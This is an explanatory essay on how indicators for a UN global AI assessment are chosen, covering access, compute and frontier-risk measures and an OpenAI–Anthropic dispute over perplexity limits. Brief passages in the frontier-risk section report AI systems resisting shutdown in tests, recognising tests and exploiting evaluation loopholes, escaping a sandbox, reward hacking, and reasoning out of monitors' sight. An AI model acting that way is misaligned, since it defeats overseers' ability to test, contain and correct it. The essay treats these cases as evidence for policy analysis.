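# The politics of choosing indicators for a global AI assessment

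## What a global AI assessment is and how its indicators set the agenda

A global AI assessment is a recurring international review of the state of artificial intelligence, its benefits and its risks, written by experts so that governments can work from the same information. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI published its first, preliminary assessment in July 2026. These reviews rely on indicators. An indicator is a defined measure, with a unit, a data source and a method, that stands for something people care about, such as the share of a population that uses AI, the number of serious AI incidents in a year, or the fraction of the world's AI chips located in one country. The choice of indicators is political because no review can include every measure, and governments tend to notice, compare and argue about the ones it includes.

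### A stocktake with no temperature goal

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to aim for 1.5°C. Every five years they review their collective progress in a stocktake. They start each review already agreeing that temperature is the measure that ultimately matters. Scientists can calculate from the temperature goal how much greenhouse gas the world can emit, and the gap between that amount and what countries plan to emit is simple enough to report in a headline. Governments still disagree about who should cut emissions and who should pay, but they share a way to measure progress.

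AI has no equivalent of the temperature goal for the climate. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution behind the UN's work on AI, provides for scientific assessments of AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts" but sets no numerical goal for any of them. It is not obvious what such a goal could be. It could be fewer incidents, more users in poor countries or a more even spread of chips, but these can move in opposite directions. For example, a country that doubled its AI users in a year by renting everything from two foreign firms would look better on access and worse on dependence. With no agreed goal to decide between them, a stocktake of AI would have to rest on the indicators themselves, and choosing them would largely determine what counts as progress, as the temperature goal does for the climate.

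### The choices inside one indicator

Choosing even a single indicator involves at least six decisions: what to count, what unit to use, what to divide by, what threshold to set, which data source to use, and whom to compare with. Suppose an assessment is meant to show which of three imaginary countries has a problem with access to AI, and the facts are as follows.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
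|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 million | 5 million | 20 million |
| People online | 40 million | 5 million | 16 million |
| Used an AI assistant at least once in the past year | 30 million | 3 million | 8 million |
| Use one every week | 10 million | 2 million | 6 million |
| AI chips in the country's data centres | 50,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

The ranking depends on what the assessors count. If they count the share of the population that used an AI assistant in the past year, A comes last with 30%, behind C with 40% and B with 60%. If they count chips, C comes last and A is far ahead. The ranking also depends on the unit. A has ten times as many chips as B, but if A's chips are old and each does a tenth of the work of one of B's, the two are level in calculations per second.

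Changing the denominator can reverse the ranking. Dividing yearly users by the number of people online, instead of by the whole population, gives A 75%, B 60% and C 50%. Country A moves from last to first even though nothing has changed for the people who live there. Its 60 million people without an internet connection are no longer counted, and their lack of access becomes a matter for the telecommunications ministry, arguably outside the scope of an AI assessment.

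The assessors also set two thresholds, one for how often people must use AI to count as users and one for how low a country's share of users must be to count as a problem. If they call a country underserved when fewer than 35% of its people use AI, and count anyone who has tried it once in a year, only A is underserved. If they count only weekly users, A falls to 10% and C to 30%, so both are underserved, while B remains above the cutoff at 40%.

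All this assumes that the assessors know the true numbers. A household survey might find all 8 million of C's yearly users, but company records might miss half of them if those people rely on an assistant whose maker publishes nothing. C would then show 4 million users, or 20%, and drop below A. The result also depends on who is compared. If a single firm from B owned every chip in the table, A would rank first by the chips' location but have none by ownership. If A were compared only with itself, and had 15 million users a year earlier, it would look successful.

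None of these figures is false, and a real case is similar. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) includes a world map of how well AI serves each country's native languages, on a scale from 0.02 to 0.89. The data come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, so a commercial assistant that works well in a language adds nothing to the score if its maker keeps the model private. Each country gets the score of its best-served native language, which hides how well AI serves speakers of the others. Widely shared languages such as English or Spanish count for a country only if at least half the population speaks them as a mother tongue. Countries with no datasets or models appear in grey, as "no data", though one might expect them at the bottom of the scale. To the Panel's credit, the caption discloses all of this,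 but a minister who only glances at the colours will miss it.

### Indicators as a way of governing

In *Indicators as a Technology of Global Governance*, Davis, Kingsbury and Merry (2012) argued that indicators are a means of governing, like legal instruments and transfers of money. Their definition of "indicator" is narrower than the one above. It covers only a named set of data that simplifies something complicated, puts countries or other units in order, and that people can use to judge performance. Rating countries red, yellow or green would qualify, but sorting them into types without any order would not.

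Their example is the dependency ratio. A census that gives the number of people aged 0 to 14, 15 to 64 and 65 or over is only a set of data. It becomes an indicator when someone adds the youngest and oldest groups, divides by the middle one, calls the result a "dependency ratio" and repeats the calculation for other countries. For a country with 30 million children, 10 million older people and 80 million in between, the ratio is 0.5. The calculation is simple, but its name implies that a working 70-year-old depends on others and that an unemployed 30-year-old does not. A score for "AI readiness" would need an idea of what countries ought to be ready for, and readers could use the score for years without learning what that idea was.

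Davis and colleagues therefore count anyone who publishes an influential indicator as one of the governors, with or without formal power. They point to the US State Department's yearly ranking of countries on human trafficking, which moved Costa Rica down to a watch list in 2011. A tourist in Toronto could read that and go elsewhere, and if enough tourists did the same, Costa Rica would lose money. An indicator's publisher may not be the one who made it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes the PISA school rankings under its name, but an Australian consultancy prepared them under contract. Similarly, the Panel adapted its language map from an outside project on equitable access to AI.

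Indicators also shift the setting of standards from diplomats, who bargain and vote, to experts, who draw their authority from scientific knowledge. Outsiders find it hard to challenge these experts without expertise of their own. Governments that dislike the result can refuse to supply data, attack the method or produce a rival indicator. Those near the bottom of a ranking have a direct stake in contesting it.

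Davis and colleagues looked at how the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Economist* covered four well-known indicators. In the first year or two, journalists discussed the measure itself, but some years later they mostly reported its scores as facts about a country. Davis and colleagues also found that disputes over indicators could stay intense in international political forums. If press coverage of AI indicators follows the same pattern, the first set of indicators will matter more than later corrections to it. The evidence is limited, however. They looked at only three publications, their detailed case studies cover only two indices (the World Bank's Doing Business ranking and the UN's Human Development Index), and they present much of the rest as hypotheses.

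### The bodies that exist

In resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue). The Dialogue is a yearly meeting at which governments and others discuss the Panel's findings.

The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and so do not represent their governments or employers. The UN General Assembly's terms allow no more than two members to share a nationality or an affiliation, exclude UN staff, and require candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The Panel writes one summary report a year, plus shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need. It synthesises and analyses existing research, which in practice limits it to what others already measure. Its scope excludes military AI. The Assembly also wanted the reports to be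 "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". This seems to mean that the Panel may report that one country holds most of the world's computing power, but may not recommend a limit.

The Panel's members took up their appointments in February 2026, first met in March and finished the *Preliminary Report* about three months later, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report covers seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety, and represents what the Panel calls a broad consensus, so members don't have to agree with every sentence. When the United Nations (2026) announced the report on 1 July, people close to the work emphasised different concerns. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, spoke of deceptive AI behaviour and catastrophic harm. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy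 for digital technologies, spoke of divides between countries that have institutions, skills and data and those that do not. A first comprehensive report should follow in 2027.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. The meeting was not meant to produce a treaty, GDN Online reported at the time. Its outcome was an 18-page summary by the two Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who released it on 8 September.

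That document is the Co-Chairs' own account of the meeting, and states did not negotiate it line by line. The *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* entry from UN ODET, the UN's digital office, lists the four areas where the Co-Chairs saw views converging: the promise of AI for development, provided that countries build capacity as well as gain access; the persistent divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills; human rights, especially the protection of children; and the need for international cooperation. The dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, are not listed as a separate area.

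The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder because its Co-Chairs must hold consultations between governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas". These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij argues that the forum's main strength, the inclusion of every country, gives it legitimacy but also makes substantive agreement harder.

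The International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment, is older than both UN bodies. It began at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments backed a scientific review, chaired by Bengio, of the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Guterres told the same summit that the UN was an inclusive and universal platform for coordinating AI governance, according to UN News' *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight*. So the two lines of work began with different remits, one about risk and one about AI in general, but they are connected. Bengio has a chair's role in both, and the Panel cites the 2026 edition of the safety report for one of its main points, that policymakers who wait for firm evidence may find it too late to act.

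### The call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres urged states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that countries might begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to the AFP story in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). A Chinese-language account, 谭's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026), reports that he also called for comparable evaluations and shared terminology. The next day he told the Security Council that states should use the Panel and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate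 and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Anyone building indicators of frontier risk would first need comparable evaluations and shared terms, though in these accounts Guterres does not ask for an indicator set. The summit's own call to action also emphasized AI capacity in the Global South, urging governments, companies and foundations to invest more in it. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) noted, so the one-year deadline will fall to his successor.

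### Where states can influence what is tracked

Governments do not approve the Panel's text, whereas in the climate field government delegates go through the summary of each major scientific report line by line. The Panel had full discretion over the content of its first report, and its members have promised to take no instructions from any government. States that care about what the Panel tracks have to influence it indirectly, and they have quite a few ways to do so.

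UN member states wrote the mandate, and its wording changed as they negotiated. A draft that the United Nations (2025) posted in June 2025 opened by asking a multidisciplinary panel for "scientific assessments". The 24 June draft, also on the UN website, required the assessments to be "evidence-based" and the panel to have "balanced geographic representation", and both phrases survived into the resolution. Critics could later cite them to object to a measure that rests on guesses about future systems or on data from a few rich countries. The section on the Dialogue favours particular concerns more strongly. Its stated purpose is to help AI serve the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides. It mentions computing power as something developing countries lack but doesn't address who owns it.

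Appointments are another way to influence the assessment, because a specialist in African languages and a specialist in AI systems that resist shutdown will probably notice different gaps in the evidence. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people, giving "due consideration" to nominations from states, and the Assembly appoints them. The Inquirer reported that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the first Panel, and that the US complained the process was not transparent.

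The Panel has little money. The Assembly told the UN Secretariat to support it "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions, which donors must make public. The Panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder. Nothing public suggests that any of them steered the content, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on substance. But the Panel's reliance on donations limits how many meetings it can hold and how many briefs it can write.

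The briefs may be the easiest way for states to get a new topic onto the Panel's agenda. The resolution leaves them to the Panel's judgement, but the Panel has written that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". The topics it has in mind include the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and uses of AI in fields such as space and financial markets. The list is open-ended, and so far it includes neither loss of control over AI nor the concentration of computing power. A group of states that wanted a regular measure of either could ask for a brief, or raise the topic when the Panel's Co-Chairs come before the General Assembly, up to twice a year.

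The Dialogue's two Co-Chairs set its agenda. The President of the General Assembly appoints them, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Before Geneva, they circulated a first draft of the themes and structure, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Advancing transregional partnerships in challenging times*. They then organised the thematic discussions around four themes, ranging from the social and economic implications of AI to safe and trustworthy systems, which Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* lists. The United Nations published a call for governments to apply to co-chair a discussion. Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea will choose the topics for 2027. The Assembly can end or rewrite this arrangement, since it may decide on the future of both bodies' terms of reference during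 the review of the Global Digital Compact.

### No negotiation yet, and four positions

As of early December 2026, no government or UN body appears to have opened formal negotiations on a global set of AI indicators. At a meeting in Geneva, the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, asked for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress", according to its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reported that Guterres, at the same meeting, wanted countries to align on how to test systems and measure risk. Neither request included a list of measures, so any account of what a given state would want on one is, in most cases, an inference from its wider position on AI.

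Most views on which indicators to choose fall into four groups. Some people would put frontier risk first and track dangerous capabilities, loss of control, serious incidents and safeguards, because failures there could harm every country at once. Others would begin with access, capacity and shared benefits, because most countries do not build frontier AI and need to know whether they can use it, judge it and gain from it. A third group would start with the concentration of compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI, because they think whoever controls it sets the terms for everyone else. A fourth group would leave measurement to national governments, companies and smaller groups of countries that already trust one another, with no common global set of indicators.

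## The case for putting frontier risk first

A government can run a household survey to learn how many of its people use AI, but it can't easily find out whether an unreleased model in a foreign company's data centre would help someone make a biological weapon, or whether that model would shut down when ordered to. People who would put frontier risk first want a global assessment to begin with facts like these, which matter to every country and which hardly any country can establish alone.

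### Harm that crosses borders and may be permanent

The argument for putting frontier risk first begins with the fact that the harm can cross borders. An AI-assisted cyberattack can hit a hospital on another continent within minutes, and a pathogen can travel with airline passengers, so a country's own AI laws protect it only in part. Some of the harm might also be permanent. Governments often learn to regulate from failures, as they did with aircraft, but that works only if people can recover from the first serious one. They might not recover from an engineered pandemic, or from losing control of AI systems that resist correction.

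The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and slower risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. To avoid being shut down, AI systems in laboratory tests have violated their safety instructions.

Frontier risk is also easier to measure than access to AI, because companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. A few dozen careful tests a year could inform every government, while measuring access properly would take surveys in nearly 200 countries.

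The case for putting frontier risk first doesn't require catastrophe to be likely. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failure that killed all 8 billion people, the expected loss would be 8 million lives. But someone who puts the chance at 1 in 100 million would expect a loss of 80 lives, and will reasonably want to measure something else first. Nobody knows the true probability, and no proposed indicator measures it. Frontier-risk indicators track what AI systems can do and how well companies guard them, which are proxies for the danger.

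The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), states this position most fully. It covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the first edition covered. Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, help run the report's secretariat. In a foreword, the British AI minister Kanishka Narayan called for an up-to-date, shared understanding of AI capabilities.

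Company leaders have made similar appeals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Guterres asked for common baselines two months later. These statements are about risk and standards, but it is fairly safe to infer that the same people would put frontier risk at the top of a UN list of indicators.

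### Four candidate measures

Perhaps the best-known measure of frontier AI is the length of the tasks that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, can complete. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, developed the main version. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds at a fixed rate, such as half the time. Task length is the time a person takes, so an agent with a two-hour score may need only ten minutes to do a two-hour task.

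In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. The Panel cites a study in which task length doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, half an hour in February would become between 80 minutes and just under three hours by December. But the strongest agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Part of the difference is that "often" is a looser standard than "reliably", but the trend has probably steepened too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40% acceleration in METR's measure of task length to October 2024.

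Task length measures general competence, mostly on work that testers can mark right or wrong. It doesn't separate harmless skills from dangerous ones, so an agent that can complete a day-long database cleanup gets the same score as one that can complete a day-long database break-in.

Dangerous-capability evaluations address that gap. Testers ask whether a model can perform a specific harmful task, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen or evading the software that monitors it. The result is usually a judgement about whether the model has crossed a threshold, often one set by its developer, so there is no global figure to report. The closest equivalent is a finding by Bengio and colleagues that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

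A finding that testers "could not rule out" a risk is awkward to record in a table of indicators. It also depends on what the testers thought to try and whether the model behaved normally during testing. Bengio and colleagues found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If fewer models failed such tests next year, the models might be safer or just better at recognising tests.

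A count of serious incidents would be easier for a minister to grasp, since it records things that happened. But there appears to be no accepted global count. For scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, Bengio and colleagues say the harm is well documented but data on its extent and severity are limited. Any count would also depend on companies disclosing their own incidents. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain it. The count would include that incident because OpenAI disclosed it, but would miss a worse one that another company kept quiet about. A count would be even less useful to anyone worried mainly about irreversible harm, because the number of irreversible catastrophes will be zero every year until it is too late to act on the information.

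The last candidate is the share of leading developers whose safeguards outsiders have checked. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but these are the companies' own plans for managing risk. Outside checks are rarer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. If both companies follow through and no others do, the share would be 17% if the assessors count twelve leading developers, but 67% if they count only the top three.

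They would also have to decide what counts as a check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers had extensive access to study how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR, to its credit, disclosed this. A yes-or-no indicator would record this assessment as a "yes", the same as one with every document made public.

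### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, two of the companies that such indicators would cover began to argue in public about which measure to use. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as a way to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores with the proposal.

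A language model reads a text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose the text is "She opened the door", and that after "She" a model gives "opened" a probability of 1/8, then "the" 1/2 and "door" 1/4. Multiplied together, these make 1/64. The cube root of 1/64, which is the typical probability per word, is 1/4, and perplexity is the inverse of that, so 4. On average the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model might give the same words 1/4, 3/4 and 2/3. The product is 1/8, the cube root is 1/2, and the perplexity is 2. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

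perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Developers usually report the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss. The loss is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, OpenAI's published figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for its latest models. These must be logarithms, because perplexity can't go below 1. If they are natural logarithms, as is standard, the models went from choosing among 2.7 options to choosing among fewer than 2.3. Over this seemingly small range, they also went from fluent conversation to results on open problems in mathematics.

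Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay below them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full the passage in which he expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on the company's behalf. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that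 broke the rules.

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 set out these drawbacks in detail.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, the developer then rewards it for solving problems, writing working code and so on. A model's loss reflects only pretraining. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for the loss of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

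| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the same loss of 0.279 while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

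This objection seems decisive against using loss alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved a great deal. The opposite mismatch appeared early in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began falling roughly 4 to 10 times faster without a matching acceleration in the capability index, according to 机器之心's report of METR's analysis.

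Kaplan's second drawback is that loss is easy to game. A developer could adjust the last phase of pretraining, or train partly towards some other objective, and get a worse loss but an equally strong finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. To look weaker on a broad capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse model or lie about how capable its model is, and an auditor has a fair chance of catching the lie.

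A developer could also get a different number without trying to cheat. Davidmanheim noted that Anthropic's software cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's does. In the earlier example, the first model gave "door" a probability of 1/4. If another company's software splits the word into "do" and "or", and its model gives each half a probability of 1/2, the chance of the whole word is still 1/4, but the perplexity per token is 2 instead of 4. Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for the first Claude in 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. If these were read on OpenAI's scale without adjustment, every Claude model would already be past the 0.68 to 0.70 window. A shared limit would require the same test text and the same unit for everyone, and neither exists yet.

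The third drawback is that developers who may not improve pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to raise its score by illegitimate means. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

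Kaplan's other evidence comes from four Claude models that went through the same later training. In automated audits, their scores for misaligned behaviour (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. The difference is modest, and all four models come from one company. Kaplan called the result preliminary, since the largest model was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested.

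OpenAI worries about the opposite. As pretraining improves, models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor models by reading their written reasoning will see less of it. Kaplan accepts that this is happening but expects monitoring models to improve as well. Nobody has settled which of the two risks is larger.

Pachocki's proposal withstands some of these objections. Loss doesn't hit a ceiling the way most tests do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It may also signal, though vaguely, abilities that nobody has thought to test for. In a reaction that Mowshowitz collected, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how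 much AI is speeding up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise recommends tracking how much of the work on new models AI does and whether monitoring is improving.

### Whom each yardstick would constrain

A limit on loss would restrict companies with the strongest pretraining, but not those that get more out of reinforcement learning on a smaller base model. A limit on training compute would restrict whichever company uses the most compute in a single run. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, but Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fell below that, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold ten times lower, which would presumably cover more of its own models.

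Anthropic might be the first company to reach a limit on the capability of finished models. On its index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, so a limit of 178 would stop Anthropic's model and allow OpenAI's. The comparison is rough because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their publicly available versions. Still, it is hard to explain the dispute simply as each company backing the measure that suits it.

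OpenAI and Anthropic control the evidence for this argument. They supply almost every number in it, and both have stronger models that they have not released. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3, well above anything it sells. An assessment that covered only public models would understate the frontier by an amount that outsiders could not check.

For a global assessment, whether a measure is used as a limit or only reported matters more than whether that measure is loss or a capability index. Kaplan's points about gaming and reinforcement learning apply to loss as a limit, because a limit gives companies a reason to distort the measure. The Panel can't impose limits, but it could publish loss beside two or three other measures. Companies would then have less reason to manipulate any of them, at least until some government wrote one into law.

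### What other countries would get from it

A government in Nairobi or La Paz may see a set of indicators like this as a report about other countries. The tables would cover perhaps a dozen companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese. Most governments could do nothing to change the numbers, and their countries would appear in the assessment only as places that might be harmed. The countries that build frontier AI would get a shared account of their own industry's problems, and possibly a reason to keep the strongest models from foreign customers.

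India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used his foreword to the International AI Safety Report to endorse evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. He also wrote that, for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and that fair access to compute and data is essential. He did not discuss indicators for a UN assessment, but a list that covered only frontier risk would leave out inclusion, readiness and access.

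Supporters usually reply that countries with weak defences have the most to fear from misuse. A criminal can use AI to break into a bank in a country with no AI industry, and may prefer countries where banks update their software late and the police have few specialists. The Panel's findings support part of this argument. The Panel warns that advanced AI may let novices attempt fraud, cyberattacks and misuse of biotechnology, and it found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The United States and Britain can run their own tests, but for a government with no testers, a published test result may be the only one it gets.

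There is less evidence that weakly defended countries would suffer most. The Panel wrote that many present harms fall disproportionately on disadvantaged populations, but a disadvantaged population is not the same as a poorly defended state. Rich countries also have more money and more critical systems online, so attackers have more targets there. The reply is still plausible, and if it is right, it counts against the usual list of frontier measures. None of the four candidates measures whether a country could detect an outbreak early or restore a hospital's computers after an attack. A frontier-risk set that measured exposure would need those figures for every country, including those with no AI companies.

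Bengio and colleagues narrowed their report partly to complement the UN Panel, which covers the broader effects of AI. Governments outside the frontier countries can fairly ask why the UN's assessment should put frontier risk first when a specialised report already covers it. One answer is that only about 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers to the specialised report, while all 193 UN members can question the Panel's findings at the Dialogue.

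## The case for measuring access, capacity and shared benefits

Most of the UN's 193 member states must get AI from other countries or go without it. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. A health ministry in Malawi, for example, needs to know whether any model works in Chichewa, who could check it, and whether patients would be better off.

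An assessment that tracks only AI's dangers leaves out the harm of going without it. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The Panel credits AI, together with an existing care network, with saving thousands from preventable blindness. A count of AI incidents would not include people who went blind in a country without such a programme.

Governments could also use a list of dangers to justify restrictions that fall on everyone else. For example, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pose risks because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can neither monitor nor recall the models. But local developers can also adapt them, sensitive data can stay in the country, and no foreign company can cut off access. The Panel describes both these risks and benefits. An assessment that recorded only the risks would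 give governments a reason to stop publication of such models without showing what other countries would lose.

When developers built models in 2026 that were very good at finding software flaws, they gave access only to selected organisations. An indicator of safeguards would count this as a success. A hospital outside the selected group might disagree, because it must face attackers without the best tool for defence. The restriction may still have been right, since a model that helps criminals threatens that hospital too, but the hospital's position is a good reason to measure the harm restrictions cause as well as the risk they reduce.

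### What governments and campaigners have asked for

In 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese proposal on international cooperation to build AI capacity. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of a UN advisory body, examined seven prominent non-UN AI governance initiatives and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. The Panel's mandate also includes helping to inform and improve capacity-building efforts (South Centre, 2026). The Assembly approved the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2.

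The G77's 134 members negotiate on AI as a bloc, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by Tony Oweke, a former representative of the group. If they voted together, they would have more than two thirds of the votes in the Assembly. Judging by its members' wider positions, the group would probably put access indicators first. At India's AI summit in February 2026, Amit Shukla of the Indian foreign ministry argued that only countries with AI capabilities can get the technology's full benefits, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). Brazil's technology ambassador, Eugenio Garcia, committed two federal universities to a UN-supported network of AI training centres. Lacina Koné, who heads Smart Africa, an alliance of 42 countries and organisations, told the Dialogue in Geneva that people want better jobs,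 health, education and public services, not better AI, eTrade for all reported. Taken literally, his argument supports measuring jobs and health rather than AI use.

China has made the largest offer. Around the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, it announced a plan for AI development cooperation that promises "global public scientific goods" for the Global South, and set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in the city. Asia Times (2026) reported AI partnerships with 28 nations. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China saw an opportunity for China to make other countries dependent on its technology. China has also shown concern about risk. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that Xi Jinping's speech contained his first known reference to losing control of AI. China might well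 accept indicators of risk alongside indicators of access, though neither it nor the other governments discussed here appear to have proposed a list.

Civil society groups from the Global South have their own version of this position, which is harder on companies. *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (Association for Progressive Communications, 2026), which the forum wrote with the Global South Alliance shortly before the Geneva meeting, makes five demands. The two coalitions want an end to "AI extractivism", by which they mean that the South supplies cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water for systems it doesn't control. They also want countries to apply the climate diplomacy principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which all countries have duties but rich countries have larger ones. The other demands are action against corporate impunity,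 fairer rules for data, and investment in public computing power.

Indicators that fit the two coalitions' demands would include what data workers earn, how much water data centres use and who owns the systems.

### From access to benefit

The Panel describes five stages through which AI affects an economy: technology, access, adoption, diffusion and economic outcomes. Technology is what AI systems can do. Access to things such as internet connections and cloud services determines who can use AI. Adoption happens when people and firms build AI into their work, and diffusion is AI's uneven spread across firms, sectors and countries. Economic outcomes are changes in productivity, wages and jobs.

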